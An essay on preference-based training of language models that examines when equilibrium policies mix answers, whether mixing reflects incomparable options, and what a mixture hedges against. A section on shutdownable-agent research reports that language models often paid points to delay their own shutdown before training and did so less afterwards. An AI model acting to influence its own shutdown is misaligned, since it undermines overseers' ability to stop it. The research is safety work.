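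If one response has a weight of 10 and all the others have a weight of 1, 91% of the population prefers it to any given rival. In a panel of three, a given rival still has a 2.3% chance of getting at least two votes, so on average about two out of 100 rivals will beat the higher-weighted response. In a panel of 101, the chance that any of those rivals wins a majority is practically zero. The theorem is therefore good evidence that small panels produce cycles, but not that large populations do.

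Maura-Rivero and colleagues also think a Condorcet winner is unlikely when the options are all possible texts, because there are so many. Their example is a request to summarise the French Revolution. There may be no summary that beats all the others, so the Smith set may contain several good ones. Mixing those would vary the wording and emphasis, which is very different from hedging between "go" and "stay".

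### Cycles in real preferences

Political elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. According to Brandl and colleagues, Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox can occur but is probably not widespread.

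Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of rankings. Only about 74% of the 22,309 internet polls that Todd and Volić examined had one, although ties may account for some of the rest. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. In that large collection of rankings, 86% of cases had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, which requires a cycle. That share was 35% for rankings of cities.

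The number of options explains part of the difference. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with fifty. A prompt has far more possible responses than an election has candidates, and often only a few judges in place of many voters.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *TASTE*. They asked two panels of five professional designers to rank four AI-made designs for each prompt, on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size, five people and four items, from existing datasets.

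| What five people ranked | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Anything, at random | 21.1% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-made graphic designs | 6.2% to 15%, depending on the criterion |
| AI-made photo-style images | 6.0% |

These figures are upper limits on how often an equilibrium policy would mix, since some of the cycles may be among lower-ranked options. Zhu and colleagues also used the rates to study how the designers disagreed. They argue that the rate would be higher than for random rankings if the designers formed opposed factions, each with its own consistent taste, and lower if they shared a weak order from which individuals departed by chance. None of the nine criteria had a rate above 21.1%, so they conclude that the designers shared a weak order. Only four of the nine rates were significantly below the random rate, so the evidence is less clear for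 the other five criteria.

If they are right, many of these cycles are accidents of a five-person panel and would disappear in a larger one. There would then be no opposing camps, which would count against interpreting a mixture over the four designs as a compromise between camps.

Evidence on text is less direct. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports on votes among a selection of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes did not fit a single consistent order but still had a Condorcet winner. However, they rank whole models over many prompts, and a model that wins overall may well lose on a particular prompt. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses cycles among responses to a single prompt, in test sets of 216 to 363 cases, but it constructs them by letting one criterion, such as honesty, decide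 one comparison and another, such as helpfulness, decide the next. The sets show how a conflict between values can produce a cycle, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Between the equilibrium and the trained model

Even when the preferences do contain a cycle at the top, a trained model may not have the equilibrium probabilities. The penalty ties it to the reference policy, as the formula for the penalised game showed, and many training methods also tie each version of the model to the one before. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, derive such a method for image generators. Its ideal update is

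new(y) is proportional to reference(y)^g × previous(y)^(1 − g) × exp(P(y over previous) / s)

where g, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two anchors and s limits the size of each step. If training continues until the policy stops changing, the new and previous policies are identical, and the formula reduces to the penalised equilibrium with t = g × s. If engineers stop earlier, the probabilities still depend partly on where the model started and how far it had got.

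Self-play may also fail to settle. When a model favours red, green wins more often, because green beats red. The model then shifts towards green, which gives blue the advantage, and so on around the cycle. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers the average of all the policies that training produces, but the practical version of their method keeps only one. They saw the effect in a simulated four-legged robot whose preferred direction of travel ran in a circle. During training, the robot's final position kept circling, so it matched the expected mixture only on average. A language model that behaved like this might name green almost every time if engineers saved it while it favoured green.

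Keeping every earlier version of a large model and choosing among them at random would solve the problem, but Zhou and colleagues think this requires too many resources. Their method, EGPO, takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. They proved that the final policy converges to the penalised equilibrium if the win rates are exact and each response has its own adjustable parameter, which isn't the case in a neural network. With noisy win rates, the policy only gets within a certain distance of the equilibrium, and their bound on that distance is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty therefore moves the equilibrium closer to the true minimax winner but loosens the bound on how far the policy may be from that equilibrium.

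Errors in the preference model can change the equilibrium that training aims for. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 52% prefer A to C. A is the Condorcet winner and should get all the probability. If the preference model estimates the last figure at only 49%, the modelled preferences form a cycle, and the unpenalised equilibrium gives A and C 48% each and B the rest.

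Language models used as judges also produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), judges preferred one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Training against such a judge could yield a mixture even if every person asked had the same consistent ranking.

The sampling temperature, a setting that engineers or users choose after training, changes the probabilities again. A temperature of one leaves them unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the likelier words. At 0.5, the software squares each word's probability and rescales the results. One-word answers with probabilities of 29%, 14% and 57% would then appear 19%, 5% and 76% of the time. At zero, the model always gives the most likely word. In the example from *Heads or Tails* (2025), a model that gives "Heads" only a slightly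 higher probability than "Tails" then answers "Heads" to every request for a coin flip. An equilibrium policy run at temperature zero is therefore a pure policy, whatever mixture the model learned.

### Variety and deliberate randomness

Evaluations of equilibrium training often measure win rates, which do not show whether a model mixes. Zhou and colleagues trained another small Gemma 2 model on prompts about safety, and the best versions beat the reference policy in about 77% of comparisons and beat every rival method. A model that always gave the Condorcet winner would also do well on this test. To detect a mixture, researchers would have to give the model the same prompt many times and count how often it makes each recommendation.

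There is more evidence about how other kinds of training reduce variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists studies in which models became repetitive after reward-based training even though several answers were valid, and attributes this to the goal of maximising the average score. But variety can shrink before preference training begins. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), researchers trained a model to imitate good moves in simple board games. It played more accurately but often lost more variety than the gain in accuracy required, especially when it reasoned before moving. Showing it several equally good moves for each position restored some variety.

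This matters for equilibrium training because self-play compares only the responses that the model produces. If imitation has taught a model to say "stay" every time, "go" is never compared with it, so "go" cannot gain probability however many people prefer it. In the colour experiment, forced sampling of all three colours prevented this.

The software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so a model can follow a mixed policy without running a lottery in words. Models that try to randomise in words can get the odds wrong. For *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 to output 1 with a probability of 0.75 and 0 otherwise. In one reply, the model proposed flipping a fair coin three times and outputting 0 only if all three flips came up heads, which gives 1 with a probability of 0.875. The model then made up the flips. The researchers' remedy is to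 prompt the model to accept or reject proposed draws.

The distinction is less clear for a model that reasons before it answers. Whether such a model recommends going or staying depends on a long series of random word choices, and the probability of "go" is the combined probability of all the lines of reasoning that lead to that answer. Instructing the model to recommend each option half the time would not guarantee an even split.

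The equilibrium-trained models in these studies are experimental versions of openly available models, including Gemma 2 and the two image generators that Hu and colleagues used, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing data for reward models, describes the opposite approach to cycles. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. It traces such cycles to near-ties, subjective questions with several defensible answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators. Such cleaning removes labelling mistakes, but it can also remove the disagreements that would have led an equilibrium policy to mix.

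## Does mixing show that the options are incomparable?

We can't infer from a trained model's mixed answers that none of them was better than the others, because an equilibrium policy can mix options that every annotator has ranked. It can also give all the probability to one of two options that nobody can rank.

### Mixing without unranked options

Each of the three annotators in the colour example has a definite preference between any two colours, and majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The majorities therefore rank every pair, but these rankings don't fit together into an order. In decision theory, such a cycle violates transitivity, the requirement that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Leaving two options unranked would instead violate completeness, the requirement that any two options be either ranked or equal.

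This may seem to confuse what most people prefer with what is better. On the usual view, "better than" is transitive, so the three colours can't each be better than the next in a circle, and at least one majority must be wrong about which colour is better. But the colours could still be ranked. They might be equally good, or red might be best and green worst, with only the majority for green over red mistaken. The votes, and therefore the mixture, would be the same in each case.

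A small improvement to one option doesn't end a mixture over a cycle, and in this respect the mixture resembles unranked options. Suppose red is replaced by a slightly nicer red, which all three annotators prefer to the old one but rank in the same place relative to blue and green. The new red still beats blue and loses to green by two-to-one majorities, so the policy still outputs each colour a third of the time. An observer who saw only choices among all three colours might conclude that red and green were unranked, because improving red made no difference. Offering only red and green would correct the mistake, because the equilibrium policy would then always output green.

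### Unranked options without mixing

In the example of the user with a sick father, let A be an answer that recommends taking the job abroad, and B one that recommends staying. A+ is the same as A but adds useful advice on arranging care from a distance, so every annotator prefers A+ to A. Suppose every annotator finds B unranked against both A and A+. They have to choose anyway, so they pick at random, and both comparisons with B split 50 to 50.

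A policy that gives A any probability loses to "always A+", so a minimax winner gives A no probability. A+ and B tie with each other, and neither loses to A. Every mixture of A+ and B is therefore a minimax winner, whether it is even, 90 to 10, or entirely one option. In practice, the penalty would determine the mixture by pulling the model towards its behaviour before preference training.

Now suppose two annotators in every hundred switch from B to A+, so the split is 52 to 48. A+ then beats both other answers, so the equilibrium policy gives it all the probability. The annotators may have switched without finding a reason to prefer A+, perhaps because it appeared more often on the left of the screen.

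If "go" and "stay" are unranked, a little extra advice does not settle the choice between them, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect. But in the two-option game, any improvement that tips the vote settles the choice completely, so the equilibrium policy behaves like a chooser who thinks the options are equally good.

Theorists often set ties aside. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume that no two responses tie, arguing that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. An exact 50-50 split would indeed be unlikely to last with more annotators. But if the two answers are unranked, the resulting majority reflects how people pick when they have no preference, and measuring that more precisely does not make either answer better.

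### A jury of permissible orderings

The best case for linking mixtures to unranked options comes from a 2022 account by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. As Wang explains it, two options are unranked when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. A permissible ordering is a ranking that a reasonable person may hold, and there are usually several because reasonable people can weigh the relevant criteria differently. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare these orderings to jurors, and suggest that facing a hard choice is like having conflicting jurors in your head.

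A jury can have cyclic majorities. Suppose that the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla are the three permissible orderings of one person. Every pair of colours is then unranked, because each colour in the pair is ranked above the other in at least one ordering. The equilibrium policy chooses each colour with probability one third. Here the conflict between the orderings both leaves the colours unranked and makes the policy mix.

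The inference from mixing to incomparability is quite general. Suppose that the preference data come only from permissible orderings and that no ordering contains ties. If every ordering ranked X above Y, X would beat Y and every rival that Y beats, so X would do better than Y against any policy that sometimes outputs Y. Each response in an equilibrium mixture wins exactly half the time against that mixture. If Y were in the mixture, X would therefore win more than half the time, which no response can do against an equilibrium policy. Y must therefore have zero probability. So for any two responses in the mixture, the orderings disagree about which is better, and on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account that makes the two responses unranked.

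This is of limited help, because a single dissenting ordering is enough to make two options unranked, and anyone with access to the orderings could see that they are unranked without training a policy. The argument also requires every ordering to be permissible, but annotators make mistakes. An annotator who misreads an answer or believes a false claim about the father's illness still contributes to the majorities.

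Options can also be unranked when the policy does not mix. Suppose that 60% of the permissible orderings favour "go" and 40% favour "stay". The options are unranked on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, yet "go" is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always selects it. The policy would switch to "stay" if improvements to "stay" raised its share above one half, but on the jury account the options would remain unranked until the orderings were unanimous.

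The percentages raise a further difficulty. On the account, it matters only whether permissible orderings disagree, but the equilibrium depends on what share of them favours each option. Wang's example of a minor hard choice is a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose that a reasonable traveller may give cost any weight from 0.4 to 0.8, with the rest going to architecture, and that Lisbon comes out ahead when the weight on cost is above 0.65. If equal steps in this weight count equally, 37.5% of the permissible orderings favour Lisbon. But one could just as well count equal steps in the ratio of the two weights, which runs from 0.67 to 4, and then 64% favour Lisbon. The equilibrium policy would always choose Barcelona on the first way of counting and always choose Lisbon on the second, although the traveller's permissible views are the same.

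Moreover, many typical hard choices cannot produce a cycle. Sartre's student had two things to weigh, the war and his mother. Suppose that each permissible ordering adds up weighted scores for the two, and that the orderings differ only in the weights. We can line the orderings up from the one that gives the most weight to the war to the one that gives the most weight to his mother. For any two courses of action, the orderings that rank the one better for the war higher are all at the same end of the line, so any majority must include the middle ordering. The majorities therefore always match the middle ordering, and they can't form a cycle because that ordering is a consistent ranking. However many courses of action the student considers, and however torn he is, the equilibrium policy (leaving ties aside) always selects the one that the middle ordering ranks first.

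With three or more values, cycles become possible. Three job offers might differ in pay, interest and location, and each permissible ordering might give most weight to a different one of these values. If the rankings by pay, interest and location match those of Ana, Bob and Carla, the policy mixes. But whether it mixes depends on whether the conflicting rankings happen to form a cycle, not on how hard the choice is.

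### What forced choices conceal

So far the preferences behind the percentages have been known, but in practice engineers see only the annotators' choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that an annotator usually has to choose one of two answers and cannot report that the answers are incomparable.

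Wang shows that when a dataset records a traveller choosing Lisbon over Barcelona, the entry is the same whatever the explanation. The traveller may prefer Lisbon. The cities may be unranked for the traveller, who picked one arbitrarily. Or the traveller may have found the choice hard at first and formed a preference by thinking it over. The traveller might also be indifferent, or have clicked the wrong button.

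Asking annotators more questions could recover some of the difference, but adding up many annotators' choices does not. The table shows the expected answers from four groups of annotators, assuming that people without a settled preference choose at random each time.

| The annotators' state of mind | A against B | The same question again | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps with firm preferences | 50 to 50 | Nearly everyone repeats their choice | Nearly 50 to 50 |
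| Everyone thinks A and B equally good | 50 to 50 | About half reverse their choice | Everyone chooses A+ |
| Everyone finds A and B unranked | 50 to 50 | About half reverse their choice | 50 to 50 |
| One is better, but nobody can tell which | 50 to 50 | About half reverse their choice | Close to 50 to 50 |

If each annotator compares A and B only once, a preference model trained on the answers would learn the same probability of preferring A from all four groups. Repeating the question would identify the annotators with firm preferences, and slightly improving one option would identify those who think A and B are equally good. Annotators who find the options incomparable would still answer much like those who don't know which is better.

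Reversals can also mislead a system that learns from them. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a machine learns what a person wants from the person's choices, then decides whether to act or leave the decision to the person. They prove that a person who must choose between incomparable alternatives will appear irrational to the machine, because the person may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. A machine has less reason to defer to people if it models them as irrational and is too certain about what they want.

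Arbitrary picking can also create cycles. Suppose an odd number of annotators compare three answers in pairs, and everyone chooses at random. Each of the three majorities is equally likely to go either way, which gives eight equally likely patterns. Two are cycles and the other six have a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy mixes a quarter of the time and is otherwise pure. These odds are the same whether the annotators find the answers equally good, find them incomparable, or have not read them.

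### Can the policy's randomness identify a hard choice?

Policy entropy can be computed from the policy, without going back to the annotators, and is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. A policy that gives two options equal probability has an entropy of one bit, and one that splits them 90 to 10 has about 0.47 bits. Wang rejects high entropy as a sign of a hard choice because uncertainty and equality can spread the probabilities just as evenly.

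Equilibrium policies strengthen this objection. The colour mixture has the maximum entropy for three options, 1.58 bits, even though each annotator is certain of their ranking. When 60% of permissible orderings favour "go", the policy has zero entropy even though the options are unranked.

Wang goes further and argues that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish unranked options from equality or uncertainty. This is too strong for equality. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, the economists Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe a person who chooses evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. By the reasoning of the small-improvement test, this person cannot regard x as equal to both y and z. They find it more reasonable to suppose that the person cannot compare x with the other two. The answers above follow the same pattern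 of choices, with B as x, A+ as y and A as z.

Three pairs of options reveal this, though a single pair would not have. Uncertainty is harder to rule out, and Ok and Tserenjigmid don't try to, since they count missing information as one reason someone might be indecisive. Wang's argument therefore holds for uncertainty but not for equality.

Ok and Tserenjigmid also prove a result that can be used to test equilibrium policies. If a person's random choices come only from indifference or indecisiveness, then any option they sometimes choose from a large menu is one they must also sometimes choose from every smaller menu that contains it. The colour policy fails this test because it outputs blue a third of the time when all three colours are available, but never when the only alternative is red. Someone who is indifferent or indecisive chooses among the options to which they prefer no other.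 A cycle has no such options, because each colour loses to another, so the policy's randomness cannot come from a lack of preference in this sense.

The test is weaker for a model trained with a penalty, because such a model gives at least a tiny probability to every response the reference policy might produce. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that anyone who gives every option some chance passes automatically. They mention a person who chooses x over y 99% of the time, who passes but more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. For a trained model, the size of the change therefore matters. If blue's probability fell from a third to almost nothing when green was removed, indecision would be a poor explanation.

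### Letting annotators answer "cannot compare"

Another remedy is to let annotators choose "incomparable" as well as "equally good" when they compare two answers. Wang doubts this would work on a large scale. Annotators would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful thought, and most people are unfamiliar with the concept. A small group of experts might manage it, but they would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy.

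Some of the difficulty may come from how the question is worded. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* applies Ruth Chang's point that options are comparable or incomparable only with respect to some consideration. Helpfulness and harmfulness may have no common unit, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is still better for humanity than explaining it. The post therefore recommends asking annotators which response they prefer with respect to a stated consideration, such as benefit to humanity. This might help annotators who hesitate only because they don't know what to compare. It would not help with the sick father, where the user may already know that the question is what to do all things considered.

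The repeated and slightly improved questions in the table avoid part of Wang's objection, because annotators would only have to choose between options, without needing the concept of incomparability. However, engineers would have to collect several comparisons for each one they collect now, and the method still does not separate uncertainty from a lack of ranking between the options.

Better data would also need a training method that can use them. A preference model assigns one number to each pair, so engineers might record "cannot compare" as half a vote for each answer. The pair would then look the same as one whose answers the annotators had called equally good. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learning method must not assume people can rank every pair, and Wang suggests using several reward models that have to agree.

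### Agents trained to choose at random

Some researchers instead train agents to choose at random so that they will lack a preference, with the aim of building systems that don't resist being shut down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, say that an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They want an agent to have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but not between those that end in shutdown after different lengths of time.

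They tested the idea in small grid mazes where a simulated agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent runs through the same maze many times without remembering earlier runs. For a coin of value c, the reward in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long run first, choosing it again multiplies the second reward by about 0.95, while switching to the short run multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent without memory cannot alternate on purpose, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

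Agents trained this way chose between the two lengths almost evenly, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, compared with 0.20 bits for agents trained only to collect coins. They collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, while the coin-only agents collected 94%.

Random choice between two lengths does not by itself show that the agent finds them unranked, because an indifferent agent would also choose at random. Thornley and colleagues accept this and add a small-improvement test. Agents preferred a long run with a two-point coin to a long run with a one-point coin, but chose at random between each of these and a short run with a one-point coin. A single agent with all three dispositions could not be indifferent between the lengths. However, Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each maze, so the claim that a single agent would show the whole pattern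 remained a prediction.

Unlike an equilibrium mixture of two options, this randomness persists when one option is improved, because the training rewards it directly. Dividing by m cancels any advantage that one length has in coins. Even when Thornley and colleagues left out this division, entropy stayed above 0.5 bits (a split of about 89 to 11) as long as one coin was worth between 0.1 and 10 times as much as the other.

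In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method from these simple agents to neural networks, including language models. An online account of the paper gives the fullest results for language models, covering Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts described a task and offered better and worse results for each of two running times, one shorter and one longer. In one prompt, the best result scored 7 points in the shorter time and 10 in the longer. Before training, Qwen gave the longer options a probability of 99.5% and Llama 78.9%. After training, these fell to 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost always avoided the worse result for each running time.

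The researchers then tested whether the models would give up points to influence when shutdown happens. In one prompt, a model drafts a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late shutdown with a score of 9. The model can change the odds to 30% early and 70% late, but this lowers its score by one point in either case. Changing the odds raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5. A model with no preference between early and late shutdown should leave the odds alone, because changing them loses a point whichever happens. Training reduced the average probability of changing the odds from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

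An agent's refusal to pay to change the odds gives evidence, beyond what a count of its random choices can provide, that it does not favour one outcome. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that randomizes and then pays to change the odds to a person who freely decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it. The evidence is incomplete, since the models paid with a probability well above zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for both lengths, so it may have learned partly to avoid changing the odds.

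The earlier objection also applies to using random choice as evidence about the options. Thornley and colleagues remark that if a person chooses X over Y 60% of the time, we are inclined to think that the person lacks a preference. But the person might have a preference and make mistakes, as in Ok and Tserenjigmid's example. The objection doesn't apply if random choice is used to define what "lacking a preference" means for an agent, because that definition doesn't claim that the options themselves are unranked.

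The designed lack of preference also goes much further than ordinary incomparability, where a large enough improvement to one option normally settles the choice. Sartre's student, for example, would presumably have stayed at home if he had been unable to contribute anything to the war. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent designed this way keeps randomizing however many more coins it could collect in a longer run, so the loss in performance has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be a more intuitive measure of usefulness, but an agent that maximized it would always choose the longer run and might resist shutdown.

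By Thornley and colleagues' definition, the equilibrium policy for the three colours has a preference between every two colours, because when offered only those two it always chooses the one that the majority prefers. These preferences form a cycle, which Thornley and colleagues expect a capable agent to avoid.

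## What does a mixed policy hedge against?

A mixed policy could be a sensible precaution even if it doesn't show that the options are unranked. A hedge gives up some of the best case to improve the worst case, as insurance does. To judge whether an equilibrium policy is a good hedge, we need to know which worst case it improves.

### A rival who cannot see the draw

In the cycle where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The table compares it with the three pure policies, counting a tie as half a win.

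| Policy | Against "always A" | Against "always B" | Against "always C" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Always C | 55% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Equilibrium mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mixture guarantees a 50% win rate, compared with 45% for the best pure policy. In exchange, it gives up the chance of a 60% win rate against a rival who happens to choose B.

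The guarantee holds against a rival who knows the policy's probabilities but not which response it will give. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, describes the same situation in rock-paper-scissors. If your opponent will learn your probabilities before moving, but not your move, you should play each move with probability one third.

A rival who also saw the draw would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The mixture would then win only 42% of its comparisons (0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.40). "Always A" would still win 45%, so it would be the better policy.

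Users, such as someone asking whether to take a job abroad, are not trying to exploit the model's predictability. The closest real counterpart to such a rival is a competing developer, who could query the model thousands of times, estimate its probabilities, and train another model to beat it on a website where people compare answers. The competitor could win 55% of comparisons against "always A" by always giving C, but no strategy would win more than half against the mixture. The mixture therefore protects the first developer's ranking, but does little for the person asking about the job.

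The equilibrium gives some protection against uncertainty about how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues study a policy's distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that policy delivers. They assume that each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities on a common scale multiplied by a number η. A larger η means that annotators more reliably choose the response they prefer. For large η, the maximal lottery's distortion is at most about η/2, and no other rule that uses only anonymous pairwise choices has a better worst case. The bound is loose, since at η = 20 it allows the best policy to deliver about ten times as much average utility as the maximal lottery. It also applies only to average utility, so it gives no guarantee for any particular user.

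### Before and after the draw

The guarantee applies before the policy draws a response. Whichever response it draws, a majority would have preferred another, as with the three colours. If it draws A, 55% prefer C; if it draws B, 60% prefer A; and if it draws C, 60% prefer B.

Someone who prefers a mixture to the options in it is worse off, by their own standards, as soon as they learn which option has come up. They would rather not know, or would rather draw again. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers this the central difficulty with any such preference.

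For example, someone who judges policies by their worst-case win rate values the mixture at 50%. If C comes up, the value falls to 40%, and they will wish they had chosen "always A", which guaranteed 45%. But if they switch to A whenever B or C comes up, they are following "always A" and have lost the 50% guarantee that made them randomize.

The difference matters less to a developer, who sees millions of draws. Over a million independent comparisons with the same rival, the mixture's win rate would almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of one half. A user who asks once gets a single answer, and a good answer to somebody else does not make up for a bad one. (Whether an equal chance of a good answer would be fair to users is a separate question.)

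In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that NLHF uses only the average win rate, so it treats a policy that occasionally produces a terrible answer like one that never does. In their risk-sensitive games, each response's score gives extra weight to the rival responses it does badly against. One such score is the average over the worst quarter of outcomes.

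The most cautious version would score each option only by its worst pairing, so A would score 45%, and B and C 40% each. With a penalty of strength 0.01 and a reference policy that gives the three options equal probability, the equilibrium formula would then give A a probability of nearly 99%. Caution about individual draws therefore favours an almost pure policy, which is also the policy that does best against a rival who sees the draw.

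Horwitz and colleagues tested less extreme versions on prompts about safety, counting an answer as a win only if it was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, their best risk-sensitive model won 37% of comparisons, while a similar model trained on averages won 27%. The difference is only suggestive, because the sample was small and each figure had a margin of roughly ten percentage points. The risk-sensitive models' scores also varied three to five times less than those of the model they were trained from. Horwitz and colleagues count this predictability as an advantage, but steadier scores don't show how often the models changed their recommendations, because two opposite recommendations can earn similar scores.

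### The expected-utility objection

Decision theorists have a more general objection to randomizing. An expected-utility maximiser assigns a probability to each state of the world and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by those probabilities. A mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its options, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

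Suppose a developer wants to win comparisons and thinks a rival is equally likely to answer A, B or C. "Always A" would win 51.7% of comparisons on average, "always B" 50%, "always C" 48.3%, and the mixture 50%. The developer should therefore always answer A. Randomizing would be reasonable only if two or more options tied for best, and even then it would be unnecessary.

The objection still applies in equilibrium. If the rival uses the equilibrium mixture, every policy over the three responses wins half the time, including "always B". Zollman points out that a player who knows the others are playing their part in such an equilibrium has no positive reason to play their own. Using the probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% only prevents the rival from gaining an advantage.

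One reply is that randomizing conceals a player's plans. The professional poker player Annie Duke found that an opponent, Erik Seidel, adapted to her changes in strategy faster than she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that limited her largest possible loss, and won. She needed Seidel to be unable to predict her, which does not strictly require randomizing.

Richard Bellman and David Blackwell used a simplified poker game in 1949 to show that a player can be unpredictable without randomizing. In Zollman's even simpler version, one player holds a hidden card with a number between 0 and 1, and the other's card is face up. If the visible card is 0.5, the first player should bluff with half of their losing cards. They could toss a coin whenever they hold a losing card, or always bluff with cards below 0.25 and never with cards between 0.25 and 0.5. The opponent cannot see the card,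 so both methods are equally hard to predict. John Harsanyi later proved a more general result. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player can observe, each can make a definite choice while appearing to others to randomize.

Many game theorists now interpret a mixed strategy as a description of other people's beliefs. Each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities express everyone else's uncertainty about it. If a language model's policy gives A 40% of the time, then a user who knows the policy is 40% confident of getting A. This interpretation does not explain why 40% would be a good probability.

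Evolutionary game theorists instead interpret the probabilities as shares of a population, so 40% of users would get A. Zollman notes that this interpretation also describes a population without recommending that any individual randomize.

### When the pattern of answers matters

Icard defends randomizing for two reasons. The first is that someone who has no time to think further should take the option that looks best, and sometimes that option involves randomizing. A footballer taking a penalty may be unable to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random guarantees an even chance of picking the right one. An engineer who knows nothing about future rivals might choose the minimax winner for a similar reason. Randomizing in these cases is a stopgap, because better information would usually favour a single response.

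The second reason applies even to an ideal reasoner with a limited memory. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each one there is a 10% chance that an officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20 units, so skipping a sign costs 2 units on average. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K units in total because the wear on the car builds up.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop every time | 28.1 |
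| Skip each sign with a probability of 10% | 27.4 |
| Stop 32 times and skip 3 | 27.1 |

The best plan requires the driver to remember how many signs they have skipped. A driver without that memory does better by randomizing than by always stopping or always skipping.

A model that answers millions of people in separate conversations is in a similar position, since it usually has no access to its other answers. This matters when the value of an answer depends on how many people get it. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too crowded. If a popular model recommended that bar to everyone, the bar would be too crowded, so recommending it to a random fraction of users would work better.

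Pairwise comparisons do not measure this benefit. Annotators compare two answers side by side and are not asked what would happen if a million people followed one of them. Against a fixed rival, a policy's win rate is the average of its responses' win rates, so spreading the answers adds nothing beyond that average. A good fraction of people to send to the bar would depend on how many it can hold, but the equilibrium probabilities depend only on the margins.

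### An agent with cyclic preferences

Expected-utility theory assumes that preferences are transitive, so the objection may not apply to an agent whose own preferences form a cycle. Fishburn argued that reasonable people sometimes have such preferences. One of his examples comes from a 1954 study in which 62 students compared imaginary marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
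|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X is ahead of Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is ahead of Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is ahead of X on looks and wealth. A student who always preferred the partner with more advantages would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

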